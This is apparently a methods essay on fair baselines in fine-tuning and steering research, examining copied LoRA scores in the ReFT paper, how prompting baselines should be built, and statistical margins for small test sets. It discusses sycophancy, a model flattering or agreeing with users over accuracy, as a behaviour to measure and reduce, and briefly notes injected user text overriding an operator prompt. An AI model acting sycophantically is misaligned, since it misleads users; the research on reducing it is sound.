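In *ReFT*, an asterisk marks the copied rows. According to the captions, the commonsense scores come from *DoRA* (2024), which proposes a LoRA variant that splits each pretrained weight into a magnitude and a direction and uses LoRA to update the direction. The arithmetic scores come from *LLM-Adapters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of finetuning methods on open models. The scores for instruction following and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, come from *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind AxBench). That paper introduced RED, a representation intervention that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds another.

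Some of the commonsense scores that the ReFT team copied from *DoRA* had already been copied from an earlier paper. The LoRA row for LLaMA-7B has eight scores and an average of 74.7, and all nine numbers match the row that Hu and colleagues published a year earlier. The whole row for LLaMA-13B matches too. Hu and colleagues did not test Llama-2 or Llama-3, so the scores for those two models trace back only to *DoRA*.

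A copied score can differ from the one a method's developers publish elsewhere. NVIDIA's post on DoRA gives the same LoRA row for LLaMA-7B as *ReFT* but a different DoRA row, with 87.2 on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage) where *ReFT* has 84.8. In arithmetic, three of the four LoRA scores for each model match the main results table of Hu and colleagues. The fourth test, MAWPS, is not among the six in that table, so a reader has to look elsewhere for the source of its scores.

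| LoRA scores in *ReFT* | Who trained the LoRA | Rank | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA 7B and 13B | Hu and colleagues | 32 | 3e-4 | 3 |
| Commonsense, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B | *DoRA* | 32 (inferred) | not listed in *ReFT* | 3 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 7B and 13B | Hu and colleagues | 32 | 3e-4 | 3 |
| Instruction following, Llama-2 7B | Wu, Liu and colleagues | 16 | 3e-4 | 3 |
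| GLUE, RoBERTa-base | Wu, Liu and colleagues | 8 | set per task, 5e-4 on RTE | 20 or 40 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | Wu, Liu and colleagues | 8 | 2e-4 to 4e-4, set per task | 10 or 20 |

We can infer the rank from the reported parameter share. In LLaMA-7B, a rank-1 LoRA on the query, key and value matrices and two of the three feed-forward matrices in every layer has 1.75 million parameters. Rank 32 gives 56.1 million, or 0.826% of the model including the adapters, which exactly matches the table of results. The same calculation for Llama-3 8B gives 0.700%, also an exact match. The Llama-3 run therefore very probably used rank 32 on the same matrices, though a different rank on a different set of matrices could give the same total. We can't infer the learning rate this way because it doesn't affect the number of parameters.

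The instruction-following baseline has 8.39 million parameters, which shows that its adapters were only on the query and value matrices, where rank 16 gives that count. Wu, Liu and colleagues draw the same placement in their diagram of LoRA. Attention-only LoRA did clearly worse than feed-forward LoRA in Thinking Machines' experiments, so this baseline may be weak because of where its adapters were placed.

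### How each side chose its settings

Hu and colleagues tuned the placement and rank of LoRA's adapters, but not the learning rate. On LLaMA-7B, they tried adapters on the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and both, and then ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 increased average arithmetic accuracy from 60.0% to 61.9%, and they used rank 32 from then on, including for commonsense. It was the highest rank they tried, so a higher one might have done better. The 61.9% is also the average in their final results, which means they chose the rank on the test sets. This inflates LoRA's arithmetic score a little. They used a learning rate of 3e-4 for every method except prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors placed before the text. That rate is at the low end of the range where Lee and colleagues later found the best LoRA learning rates for mathematics on Llama-2-7B.

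The ReFT team searched much more widely for settings for its own method. For arithmetic and commonsense, it held out the last 300 examples of the GSM8K training set and used them to choose settings on LLaMA-7B. The search covered seven learning rates from 9e-5 to 3e-3, four ranks, four sets of layers, six choices of token positions, five batch sizes and five training lengths. The team chose a learning rate of 9e-4 with edits at every layer, and the parameter count implies rank 8. It then applied these settings to the other models without further tuning, but reduced training from 12 passes over the data to 6 for the much larger commonsense training set. Reported scores are averages over three seeds.

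This was a cleaner way to tune than choosing settings on the test sets. It may even have lowered LoReFT's commonsense scores, since the settings were chosen on arithmetic tasks. But LoReFT was still tuned over seven learning rates, while LoRA was tried with only one.

For instruction following, the team chose settings by training LLaMA-7B on Alpaca-52K, then trained Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback for the reported result. It kept the learning rate at 9e-4 and varied the rank, layers, positions, batch size, dropout and number of epochs. *ReFT* describes its tuning data as free of overlap with its test sets, but the team compared these settings on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark it used for the reported result. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and a language model judges whether each response is better than one from an older OpenAI model. Tuning and the final test used the same prompts but different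 models, training data and judges, which limits the advantage of tuning on the test prompts. The final score averages two seeds.

The parameter counts in this experiment are slightly inconsistent. The best settings listed, rank 4 on four layers with one edit shared by the first and last prompt tokens, come to 131,088 parameters, or 0.0019% of the model. The main result used 0.0039%, about twice that, so it probably used either rank 8, which was outside the range of 1 to 6 that the team searched, or separate edits for the first and last tokens.

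On GLUE, the ReFT team and Wu, Liu and colleagues both tuned settings for each task. The ReFT team chose LoReFT's settings from a list with nine learning rates, using one fixed seed, then averaged the scores from that seed and four others. It replaced some seeds on two unstable tasks, and on one task with RoBERTa-large it kept the best of three runs for each seed. Wu, Liu and colleagues also used five seeds and changed them for the same two tasks.

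### The scores, including those where LoRA won

The first two groups below report average accuracy. The instruction-following score is the percentage of wins on AlpacaEval, and the GLUE score averages accuracy on most tasks and correlation measures on the other two. The shares are trainable parameters as a percentage of the model's parameters.

| Task group and model | LoRA share | LoRA score | LoReFT share | LoReFT score | LoReFT minus LoRA |
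|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 0.826% | 74.7 | 0.031% | 80.2 | +5.5 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 0.670% | 80.5 | 0.025% | 83.3 | +2.8 |
| Commonsense, Llama-2 7B | 0.826% | 77.6 | 0.031% | 81.8 | +4.2 |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 0.700% | 80.8 | 0.026% | 86.6 | +5.8 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 0.826% | 46.9 | 0.031% | 42.6 | −4.3 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 0.670% | 51.1 | 0.025% | 49.6 | −1.5 |
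| Instruction following, Llama-2 7B | 0.1245% | 81.5 | 0.0039% | 85.6 | +4.1 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-base | 0.239% | 84.7 | 0.015% | 84.2 | −0.5 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 0.225% | 88.1 | 0.014% | 88.2 | +0.1 |

LoRA's clearest win is on GSM8K, where it scored 37.5 against LoReFT's 26.0 on LLaMA-7B and 47.5 against 38.1 on LLaMA-13B. *ReFT* suggests that LoReFT's edits to the prompt lose influence as the model writes a long chain of reasoning. On AQuA, an algebra test with five answer options per question, LoReFT scored 21.4 against LoRA's 18.9 on the smaller model, but both scores are about the 20% that guessing would produce.

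On GLUE, LoRA and LoReFT have nearly equal averages, but their results differ with dataset size. On both models, LoRA scored higher on the three tasks with more than 100,000 training examples, by up to 3.5 points, while LoReFT scored higher on three of the smaller tasks. Wu, Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with RED, and found that editing more of the model's activations helped mainly on the larger datasets. A plausible reason is that interventions this small run out of capacity when there is a lot to learn.

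The table also shows where "15 to 65 times" comes from. The lower end is GLUE, where LoRA trains 0.239% of the model and LoReFT trains 0.015%, a ratio of 16. The upper end matches a half-rank version of the instruction-following run, which trained 0.0019% of the model and won 84.1% of comparisons. On commonsense, the ratio is about 27.

### What the copied scores may hide

The most serious possibility is that a LoRA run partly failed. Hu and colleagues published a result that looks like this. On the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, LoRA was the best of four methods at arithmetic but the worst at commonsense, with 50.2%. Prefix-tuning, which came last in all their other comparisons, scored 58.5%. A reader who copied only that LoRA score would have had no reason to doubt it. The ReFT team did not use the GPT-J scores, but the LLaMA scores it did use came from runs with the same fixed learning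 rate.

One of those LLaMA scores, LoRA's 78.1 on HellaSwag with LLaMA-7B, is also suspicious. LoRA scored 90.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much bigger jump than on most of the other tasks, while LoReFT scored 93.1 and 95.1 with the two models. HellaSwag has about 10,000 test questions, so chance in which questions were included can't explain the 15-point difference on the smaller model. LoReFT may be better at this task, or the LoRA run may have been undertrained. HellaSwag accounts for a third of LoReFT's total lead on LLaMA-7B, and without it the average lead would fall from 5.5 to 4.1 points.

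The DoRA rows are a second reason to doubt the LoRA scores. On Llama-3 8B, a half-sized DoRA scored 85.0 and LoRA scored 80.8. In the sweeps by Lee and colleagues, tuned variants of LoRA mostly scored within a point or two of it, so a gap of 4.2 points suggests that LoRA could have scored higher with better tuning. LoReFT's lead shrinks to between 1.3 and 2.1 points when the baseline is the better of the two DoRA runs on each model. The DoRA scores are also copied, so they can't show what a tuned LoRA would reach, but they do show how much the size of the lead depends on the baseline.

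Training length also differed, so the ReFT team retrained LoReFT for three passes at a batch size of 16, as in the LoRA runs. On commonsense, LoReFT lost only 0.7 points on LLaMA-7B and 0.2 on LLaMA-13B, so the extra training does not explain its lead. On arithmetic, its average on LLaMA-7B fell from 42.6 to 39.3, which widened LoRA's lead to 7.6 points. This check equalised training length but not tuning, since LoReFT still benefited from its learning-rate search.

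There was no such check for instruction following. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained LoRA for 3 passes and RED for 10, while the ReFT team chose 12 for LoReFT after a search. Full finetuning also had 3 passes and scored 80.9, slightly below LoRA, so training may have stopped too early for both weight-based methods. But LoReFT trained on only 1,000 examples won 81.9% of comparisons, about the same as LoRA with the full dataset. That is good evidence that a very small intervention can turn a base model into one that follows instructions.

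Copying a single score can omit results from the same run that favor the other method. RED beat LoRA on AlpacaEval by 0.2 points, or about two prompts out of 805. But on six other tests of knowledge and reasoning, the same LoRA run averaged 55.1 and RED averaged 54.1. *ReFT* copied the AlpacaEval scores and did not run the other six tests as a group, so it does not show whether LoReFT also scores below LoRA on them.

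Test procedures can change a baseline score by more than the difference between methods. In an appendix, *ReFT* compares LoReFT with scores copied from the paper on VeRA, a LoRA variant. The LoRA baseline there trains the same share of RoBERTa-base's parameters, 0.239%, as the one copied into the main table. But on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scores 86.6 in the appendix and 75.3 in the main table. On average over the six tasks in both tables, LoReFT beats the main table's LoRA baseline by 0.5 points and loses to the appendix's by 3.0.

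Wu, Liu and colleagues describe two practices in earlier work that could account for much of this. Some teams started RTE and two other small tasks from a model they had already finetuned on a larger related task. Some also scored the model on the test data after every pass and reported the best result. Wu, Liu and colleagues did neither, and the ReFT team followed their procedure for its main GLUE table, so that table is the fairer of the two comparisons. However, the procedure leaves very small test sets, with only 138 questions for RTE.

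The remaining differences are probably minor, but measuring them would require a new LoRA run. For commonsense, the ReFT team reused the prompt template of Hu and colleagues but removed leading and trailing spaces, which can change how a model splits the text into tokens. For arithmetic, the team sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, to avoid a software error. It loaded its models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and a LoRA run in another format would round differently. For instruction following, it copied the decoding settings exactly, including the penalty on repeated words.

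Tracing a copied score to its source can also reveal faults in the data. The ReFT team found that the arithmetic training set built by Hu and colleagues contained test questions from three of their six test sets. On LLaMA-7B, LoRA scored between 83 and 95 on those three, far higher than on the others. The team left all three out of its comparison, although including them would have made it easier to match the earlier paper.

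### What the result supports

LoReFT's losses to LoRA on arithmetic are the most reliable part of the result. A better learning rate for LoRA would only increase its lead. Choosing LoRA's rank on test data raised its score by at most about two points over the usual rank of 8, which is less than its lead on LLaMA-7B. LoReFT in its 2024 form, with two million parameters, was a worse choice than LoRA for training these models to reason step by step.

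The commonsense result supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper. LoReFT beat a rank-32 LoRA trained for three passes, at a learning rate of 3e-4 on the two models where the rate is known. The lead appeared on four models and held after the check on training length, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. It is unknown whether the lead would hold after a learning-rate sweep for LoRA. The instruction-following result is weaker, because it rests on one model, one attention-only LoRA trained for a quarter as many passes as LoReFT, and prompts that the ReFT team had used for tuning. On GLUE, LoReFT came close to LoRA with a sixteenth of the parameters, though it was less accurate on the largest datasets.

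The claim about parameter efficiency is harder to support, because *ReFT* includes no small LoRA. A rank-1 LoRA on the same five matrices of LLaMA-7B would have been smaller than LoReFT. Wu, Liu and colleagues did test a rank-1 LoRA, using GPT-2 medium to write restaurant descriptions. It scored 64.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, compared with 67.4 at rank 8 and 64.9 for RED, which had half as many parameters as the rank-1 LoRA. LoRA therefore performed worse there at the lower rank, but the paper mentions changing only the rank, and a smaller LoRA may need a different learning rate.

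AxBench later trained both LoRA and LoReFT, but to steer a model toward concepts rather than to answer these benchmarks. A direct test would train LoRA at ranks 1 and 32 on the commonsense data with LLaMA-7B, using the ReFT team's prompts and decoding. It would sweep the learning rate at each rank on the same held-out examples used for LoReFT. The minimum sweep at both ranks would require 14 training runs in total.

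## Building the prompting baseline

Prompting baselines tend to get even less tuning than LoRA baselines, although trying a new prompt takes no training, only another pass over the tuning questions. In *Steering LLMs?*, a paper on steering with SAE features, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried 20 strengths per feature and one prompt per concept, because they reasoned that prompting has no parameters to select. But researchers still have to choose a prompt's wording, length and any examples, so an equal tuning budget has to cover those choices too.

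### Four levels of effort on one behaviour

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them rather than answer accurately. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested steering vectors for reducing it in two chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Each of their 300 philosophy questions states the user's opinion and offers two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The score is the log probability of the matching answer minus that of the other answer. For each vector, they chose one of eight strengths using half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

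The experiment has no prompting condition, so it is a good one to design a prompting baseline for. The experimenter would put the prompt before the question and read the same two probabilities, so the measure would not need to change.

**A one-line instruction** takes a minute to write and uses no data. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), which measures sycophancy over several rounds of conversation, includes a usable example: "Do not agree with statements solely because they are presented by the user." Some of the vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested came from a public library of role vectors, made from a model's activations while it played characters such as a skeptic or a judge. For these, telling the model to answer as the same character is an even closer counterpart, and neither the vector nor the instruction needs examples of sycophancy. A one-line instruction is a fair match for a ready-made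 vector applied at a single default strength, but not for a vector whose strength the experimenter has tuned.

**Another model can write the prompt** from a description of the behaviour. AxBench uses this method, and it suits interventions whose training data a model also generated from a description. For sycophancy, the prompt-writing model might write: "Users may tell you who they are and what they believe. Answer as you would if they had not. Say so plainly when you disagree, agree when they are right, and do not open with praise." This model should get the same definition of sycophancy that the experimenter used to label the intervention's data. If the experimenter also tuned the intervention against an LLM judge, the prompt-writing model should also get that judge's scores.

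**A prompt with examples** is the right match for an intervention that learns from labelled data. Kelkar and colleagues compared their role vectors with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference in activations between sycophantic and honest answers. They computed it from about 2,000 labelled pairs. Perhaps only eight of these would fit comfortably in a prompt, and the experimenter has to choose them carefully. Gemma picked option A on 93% of questions, so the honest answer should be A in half the examples and B in the other half.

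In this kind of data, the honest answer is always the one the user did not favour. A model given only such examples could learn to contradict every user, which would reduce its measured sycophancy to zero. Some examples should therefore show the model agreeing with a user who states a true fact.

**A prompt chosen on held-out data** is the fair baseline for an intervention with a tuned strength. If the experimenter tries eight strengths per vector, they also try eight prompts: an empty prompt, two one-line instructions, the skeptic role, two model-written prompts and two with examples. They score all eight on the tuning half, then run the best one, unchanged, once on the test half. This takes about as much computation as trying eight strengths. If the experimenter also tried several layers or vectors, it makes sense to have a model generate more candidate prompts.

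The prompt and the steering vectors also need the same checks. To make sure that their vectors did not simply cause disagreement, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. The model answered all 16 correctly without steering, and did the same when steered with CAA or with the skeptic or judge vector. With the devil's advocate vector, it gave 13 correct answers and three that the grader could not settle. A prompt could also simply cause disagreement, so it should be tested on the same claims.

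The researchers also tried random vectors as a control. On Qwen, at the strength used for CAA, the random vectors lowered the sycophancy score by 1.10 on average, more than half of CAA's 1.97-point reduction. The equivalent control for a prompt is an irrelevant instruction of about the same length.

### What published comparisons did

Four other papers compare steering with prompting on behaviour, personality or topics. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reduces sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B by editing SAE features that grow steadily more active as responses become more sycophantic. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tests steering on personas and formatting instructions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove irrelevant variation,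 such as topic or writing style, from a steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours.

| Paper and task | Who wrote the prompt | Prompt tuning described | Tuning of the intervention | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelkar and colleagues, sycophancy | No prompting baseline | – | 8 strengths, separate questions | No comparison |
| Bohacek and colleagues, sycophancy | Adapted from two earlier papers | None | 10 configurations reported | Tie between the best of each |
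| *What Can We Actually Steer?*, 50 behaviours | Role template ("You are …") | None | Experiments on strength and amount of data | Not comparable, because the models differ |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, three personas | Automated pipeline, five instructions per trait | None | Strength searched to match coherence | Prompting over persona vectors; the best new method over prompting |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, formatting | Instructions from the test set | None | Strength fixed | Two models each |
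| Jørgensen and Hansen, topics | GPT-4o-mini | None | 20 strengths per feature | Prompting |
| Xenos and colleagues, AxBench topics | One-line template | None | Strength and two other settings per concept | Prompting on all three models |
| Xenos and colleagues, truthfulness, personality and emotion | One-line template | None | Strength and two other settings per concept | The new steering method on all three models |

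None of these papers describes choosing a prompt on held-out data, though the intervention was tuned in most of them. This disadvantage for prompting makes its wins more convincing and steering's wins harder to interpret.

The truthfulness test of Xenos and colleagues shows the problem. It uses TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods, and multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the unmodified model scored 79.5 and the prompted model 71.9, so the prompt lowered the score. Including an empty prompt among the candidates would probably have revealed this. The new method scored 92.2, which is still 12.7 points above the unmodified model, but its 20-point lead over prompting mostly reflects the comparison of a tuned method with a bad prompt. In the personality and emotion tests, the researchers chose each steering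 strength by its score on the evaluation prompts, which gives steering a further advantage.

The same experiments include two older methods, CAA and representation engineering (RepE). RepE uses the main direction along which activations differ between two sets of examples. On Gemma, both methods beat the one-line prompt on truthfulness, personality and emotion, but each scored less than half as much as the prompt on AxBench topics. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt beat both on personality, emotion and topics. With a single untuned prompt, the ranking can therefore change from one model to the next.

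Bohacek and colleagues tested two prompts and ten configurations of their own method, SAE steering. Their score is the share of three signs of sycophancy that an LLM judge finds in a response, so lower is better. The two prompts scored 0.33 and 0.37. The best SAE configuration also scored 0.33, but the ten averaged 0.40, and seven did worse than the weaker prompt. With 50 test scenarios and the reported spread, the best of ten equally good configurations would score about 0.05 better than their average by luck, if their errors were independent. The safer conclusion is that a short borrowed prompt did at least as well as SAE steering. The paper says that all methods received the same number of training examples, but it describes the prompts only as instructions. Including examples in both prompts would have made them more comparable to the other methods.

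Persona vectors steer toward a character trait using the difference between responses that show it and responses that suppress it. They did clearly worse in both papers that tested them. In the sycophancy test they scored 0.43. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the original persona-vector code for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and compared how strongly the trait appeared when the text was equally coherent. On a 0 to 100 scale, persona vectors scored 28.9 against 91.5 for prompting on Llama-3.2-3B, 30.2 against 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 34.8 against 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B.

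Matching coherence made a large difference. When Heyman and Vandeputte let coherence fall to 80, persona vectors beat the prompt on Qwen with a score of 74.8, but the text was worse. Their best new method, trained to imitate prompting, beat the prompt by about one point on the two Llama models and by 12 on Qwen.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* used GPT-4 for prompting and Llama 3.1 8B for steering and finetuning. GPT-4 is much more capable, so a higher score for prompting might come from the model and not the method. A prompting baseline has to run on the same model as the intervention.

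### Is prompting a fair opponent?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompting baseline "can seem unfair" because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That training takes a great deal of data and computation, while a steering vector might come from a few dozen examples. If the vector loses, the model may still have a usable direction for the concept. The prompt may have won because it draws on a skill that took far more training.

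A user choosing between methods already has the trained model and doesn't have to repeat its training. If a one-sentence prompt makes the model less sycophantic, it doesn't matter to the user that the prompt works because of earlier training. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. They call the advantage of prompting "undeniably important for most practical applications", and describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

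Steering also benefits from instruction training. The vectors in these papers act on chat models, and several are computed from the model's responses to instructions. The persona pipeline that Heyman and Vandeputte used prompts the model to show a trait, keeps the responses in which a judge finds it, and computes the vector from those. This requires a model that can follow the instruction. It is therefore inconsistent to use prompted responses as training data and then call a comparison with the same prompts unfair.

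Xenos and colleagues point out that their method needs the model's internal activations, so it does not work through an ordinary text-only interface. Prompting may be the only option for someone who uses a model that way.

The objection is therefore sound for claims about what a model represents internally, but not for claims about which tool works better.

### When a prompt is the wrong comparison

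A base model has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so it may respond to a one-line instruction by writing more instructions. A prompt with examples is a better baseline because the model can continue the pattern. Bohacek, Heyman, Jørgensen, Xenos and their co-authors all used chat models, so their results do not show how steering and prompting compare on base models.

**Behaviours that are hard to put into words.** A prompt's effectiveness is limited by how well it describes the desired behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen found some evidence of this when they replaced the usual machine-written descriptions of SAE features with short topic tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Prompting scores rose along with steering scores, possibly because the simpler labels were easier for the model to interpret. For some concepts, AxBench may therefore understate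 how well prompting works when the request is clear. For a writing style that nobody can describe well, the fair baseline is a prompt with samples of that style.

A prompt can also specify details that a single vector cannot. Five of the 12 types of formatting instruction in the Heyman and Vandeputte test require one, such as the number of sections to write. A vector for "use several sections" cannot specify three sections instead of two.

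**Long conversations.** An instruction given at the start of a conversation can lose influence as the conversation grows. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, on five AxBench concepts. They counted how many replies were fluent and expressed the concept, and averaged the counts over the first three and last three turns.

| Method | First turns | Last turns | On the concept | Fluent |
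|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% | 71% | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% |
| New steering method | 93% | 80% | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% |
| CAA | 36% | 10% | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% |

Prompted replies stayed fluent but lost the concept, while steered replies had the opposite problem. By the end, the new method led by nine points, or about eight replies out of 90. This is modest evidence that the effect of instructions fades, but it is not evidence that steering in general holds up better, since CAA got much worse.

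The researchers gave the instruction only once, at the start. A stronger baseline would repeat it before each follow-up message, as *TRUTH DECAY* does with its anti-sycophancy instructions. This adds about a dozen tokens per turn.

An operator may want a model to stay honest even when a user asks it to agree. Heyman and Vandeputte cite earlier work in which injected text overrides a prompt, and other work that describes steering as more resistant to attacks. Their three benchmarks do not include users who try to override the behaviour. One test would be to add "please just agree with me" to every question and measure how much sycophancy rises with the prompt and with the steering vector. Ordinary test scores do not predict the result, so a steering method that scores below prompting on those tests could still be the better choice when users may try to override the instruction.

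**Research into mechanism.** A researcher may want to know whether an SAE feature represents baseball, and a successful prompt about baseball doesn't answer that. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped individual features and checked whether the labelled topic appeared in the output. The useful control is other features, and they compared the features their method selected with random ones, using the same source of labels for both. The selected features steered better. Prompting is still a useful reference for how well the model can write about the topic and how reliably the judge recognises it.

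### Testing the prompt and the vector together

An operator can use a prompt and a steering vector together, so the practical question is often whether adding the vector improves results over a good prompt alone. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a script to check whether responses follow instructions, such as using a required format. The table shows the results for a fixed vector applied at one layer and trained to make successful responses more probable.

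| Model | Neither | Vector alone | Prompt alone | Both | Coherence, prompt alone → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 11.6% | 72.5% | 78.9% | 84.6 → 83.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 10.7% | 66.8% | 74.2% | 88.6 → 87.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 19.0% | 61.8% | 77.6% | 81.5 → 77.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 13.4% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 94.8 → 94.3 |

Adding this vector to the prompt raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points, a benefit that a head-to-head comparison would miss. By itself, the vector did almost nothing on three of the four models, and prompting beat it by more than 40 points on all four. A plausible explanation is that the prompt supplies the details of the request, such as the number of sections, while the vector makes the model more likely to comply. A vector whose strength varies from token to token did better still, reaching 83.2% to 93.1% accuracy when combined with the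 prompt.

Heyman and Vandeputte describe the improvement from combining the two as consistent. The only exception in their results was on Gemma-2-9B, where a fixed vector at every layer lowered accuracy slightly, from 85.7% to 85.2%. Most combinations also made the text less coherent. On Mistral, coherence fell by at least four points with both the fixed single-layer vector and the token-dependent vector. Part of the gain may therefore come from trading quality for compliance.

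Testing a vector combined with a prompt requires as strong a prompt as comparing the two does. These vectors were derived from examples of each type of instruction, while the prompt only stated the instruction. A second sentence telling the model to check its format, or two worked examples, might have produced the same gain. The experimenter should choose the prompt on held-out data first and then add the vector.

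The vector's strength needs retuning with the prompt in place, because a strength that suits the unprompted model may be too high when the prompt is already changing the model's behavior in the same direction. In the sycophancy experiment, this would mean taking the best of the eight prompts and trying the eight strengths again on the tuning half, with zero as a ninth option. If zero scores best, the vector adds nothing to the prompt on that task.

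## Seeds, small test sets and noisy judges

Even when both methods are well tuned, a gap of a few points between them may be due to chance. LoRA's result depends on its random initial weights, the random order of its training data, and which training examples were drawn from the larger pool. When a model samples its output, its answer to the same question varies between runs. Different test questions or a different LLM judge would also have given a different score.

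| Source of variation | LoRA, LoReFT or a learned vector | DiffMean vector | Written prompt | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Yes | No | No | More training runs |
| Data order | Yes | No | No | More training runs |
| Training examples drawn | Yes | Yes | Only if it contains examples | Fresh draws of examples |
| Sampled text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several responses per item |
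| Test items | Yes | Yes | Yes | More items |
| LLM judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | More judges |

A prompt has no training seed, but a model that writes prompts produces a different one on each run, and some will work better than others. An experimenter who trains LoRA with three seeds should also have the model write three prompts and average their scores.

### What a "±" covers

A "±" usually covers one or two of these sources, and papers don't always specify which. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) is unusually explicit. Its "±" is the standard deviation over three or four training runs, all scored on the same questions, and the paper warns that this is neither a confidence interval nor a significance test. For the last stage of its method, the runs started from one shared checkpoint with different seeds, so the spread leaves out variation from the earlier stages. Those three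 runs scored 69.2% (the original run), 67.7% and 67.2%.

*CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors from SAE features, reports a toxicity reduction of 0.175 ± 0.011, where the "±" covers variation between two draws of training examples. Two runs are very few for estimating a spread, so a 95% interval for the mean extends about 9 standard deviations either way, compared with 2.5 for three runs and 1.2 for five. The 95% interval for the toxicity reduction would therefore be 0.175 ± 0.10.

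Rerunning the same test doesn't show how much the scores depend on which questions were chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and always repeat their answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun gives the same scores, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 agent tasks, for computing its intervals from reruns alone.

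### Margins for common test sets

If a method gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. The margin for the difference between two methods is √2 times as large if we treat their scores as independent.

| Test set | Items | Score | Margin on one score | Margin on a gap, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
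| RTE (validation set) | 277 | 80% | ±4.7 | ±6.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 40% | ±7.5 | ±10.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 40% | ±2.6 | ±3.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 50% | ±3.4 | ±4.8 |

Some of the scores that *ReFT* copied come from a 138-question RTE test set. At 75% accuracy, the margin on that set is ±7.2 points. For graded ratings, the standard deviation of the ratings replaces √(p(1 − p)) in the formula. On a scale from 0 to 2, a standard deviation of 0.7 over 100 responses gives a margin of ±0.14.

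### Paired tests

Two methods scored on the same items tend to fail on the same ones, and a paired test takes this into account. Suppose methods A and B both answer the 277 RTE items. On 245 of them, they are both right or both wrong. A alone is right on 20 and B alone on 12, so A leads by eight items, or 2.9 points. McNemar's test uses only the 32 items on which they differ. It gives the probability that 32 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12. That probability is about 0.2, so the lead could easily be chance.

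With 32 disagreements, A would have to win 23 to 9, a lead of 5.1 points, for p to fall below 0.05. The same eight-item lead would be fairly convincing if the methods disagreed less often. If A alone were right on nine items and B alone on one, p would be 0.02. In the original example, the margin on the gap is ±4.0 points with the paired calculation and ±6.7 with the unpaired one. A paired test requires both methods' results on every item, which are usually unavailable for a copied baseline score.

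Averaging several responses per item reduces the margin further. Wang estimates that at 50% accuracy on HumanEval, two typical models must differ by 11 points for p to fall below 0.05 in an unpaired test, by 8 points in a paired test, and by 2 to 4 points in a paired test with enough responses per question. Wang measured only tests with right and wrong answers, so the reduction may be different for judge ratings. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies the same arithmetic to 198 questions. Under plausible assumptions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

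Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove this noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging would remove into differences between items that averaging would not remove. When the answer is a single token, the experimenter can eliminate sampling noise by reading the token's probability directly, as Kelkar and colleagues did for sycophancy.

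### When many outputs share a concept

The formulas so far assume independent items. Tests of steering often take a list of concepts and collect several outputs for each. If the vector for one concept is poor, all the outputs for that concept will be poor, so the tenth adds little to the first nine. With m outputs per concept and a correlation ρ between outputs that share one, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

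1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 concepts, 10 outputs per concept and a correlation of 0.5 between outputs for the same concept, the variance of the mean is 5.5 times what it would be if all outputs were independent. The 1,000 outputs therefore carry as much information as 182 independent ones. More outputs per concept hardly help, since 100 concepts with this correlation can never carry more information than 200 independent outputs. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

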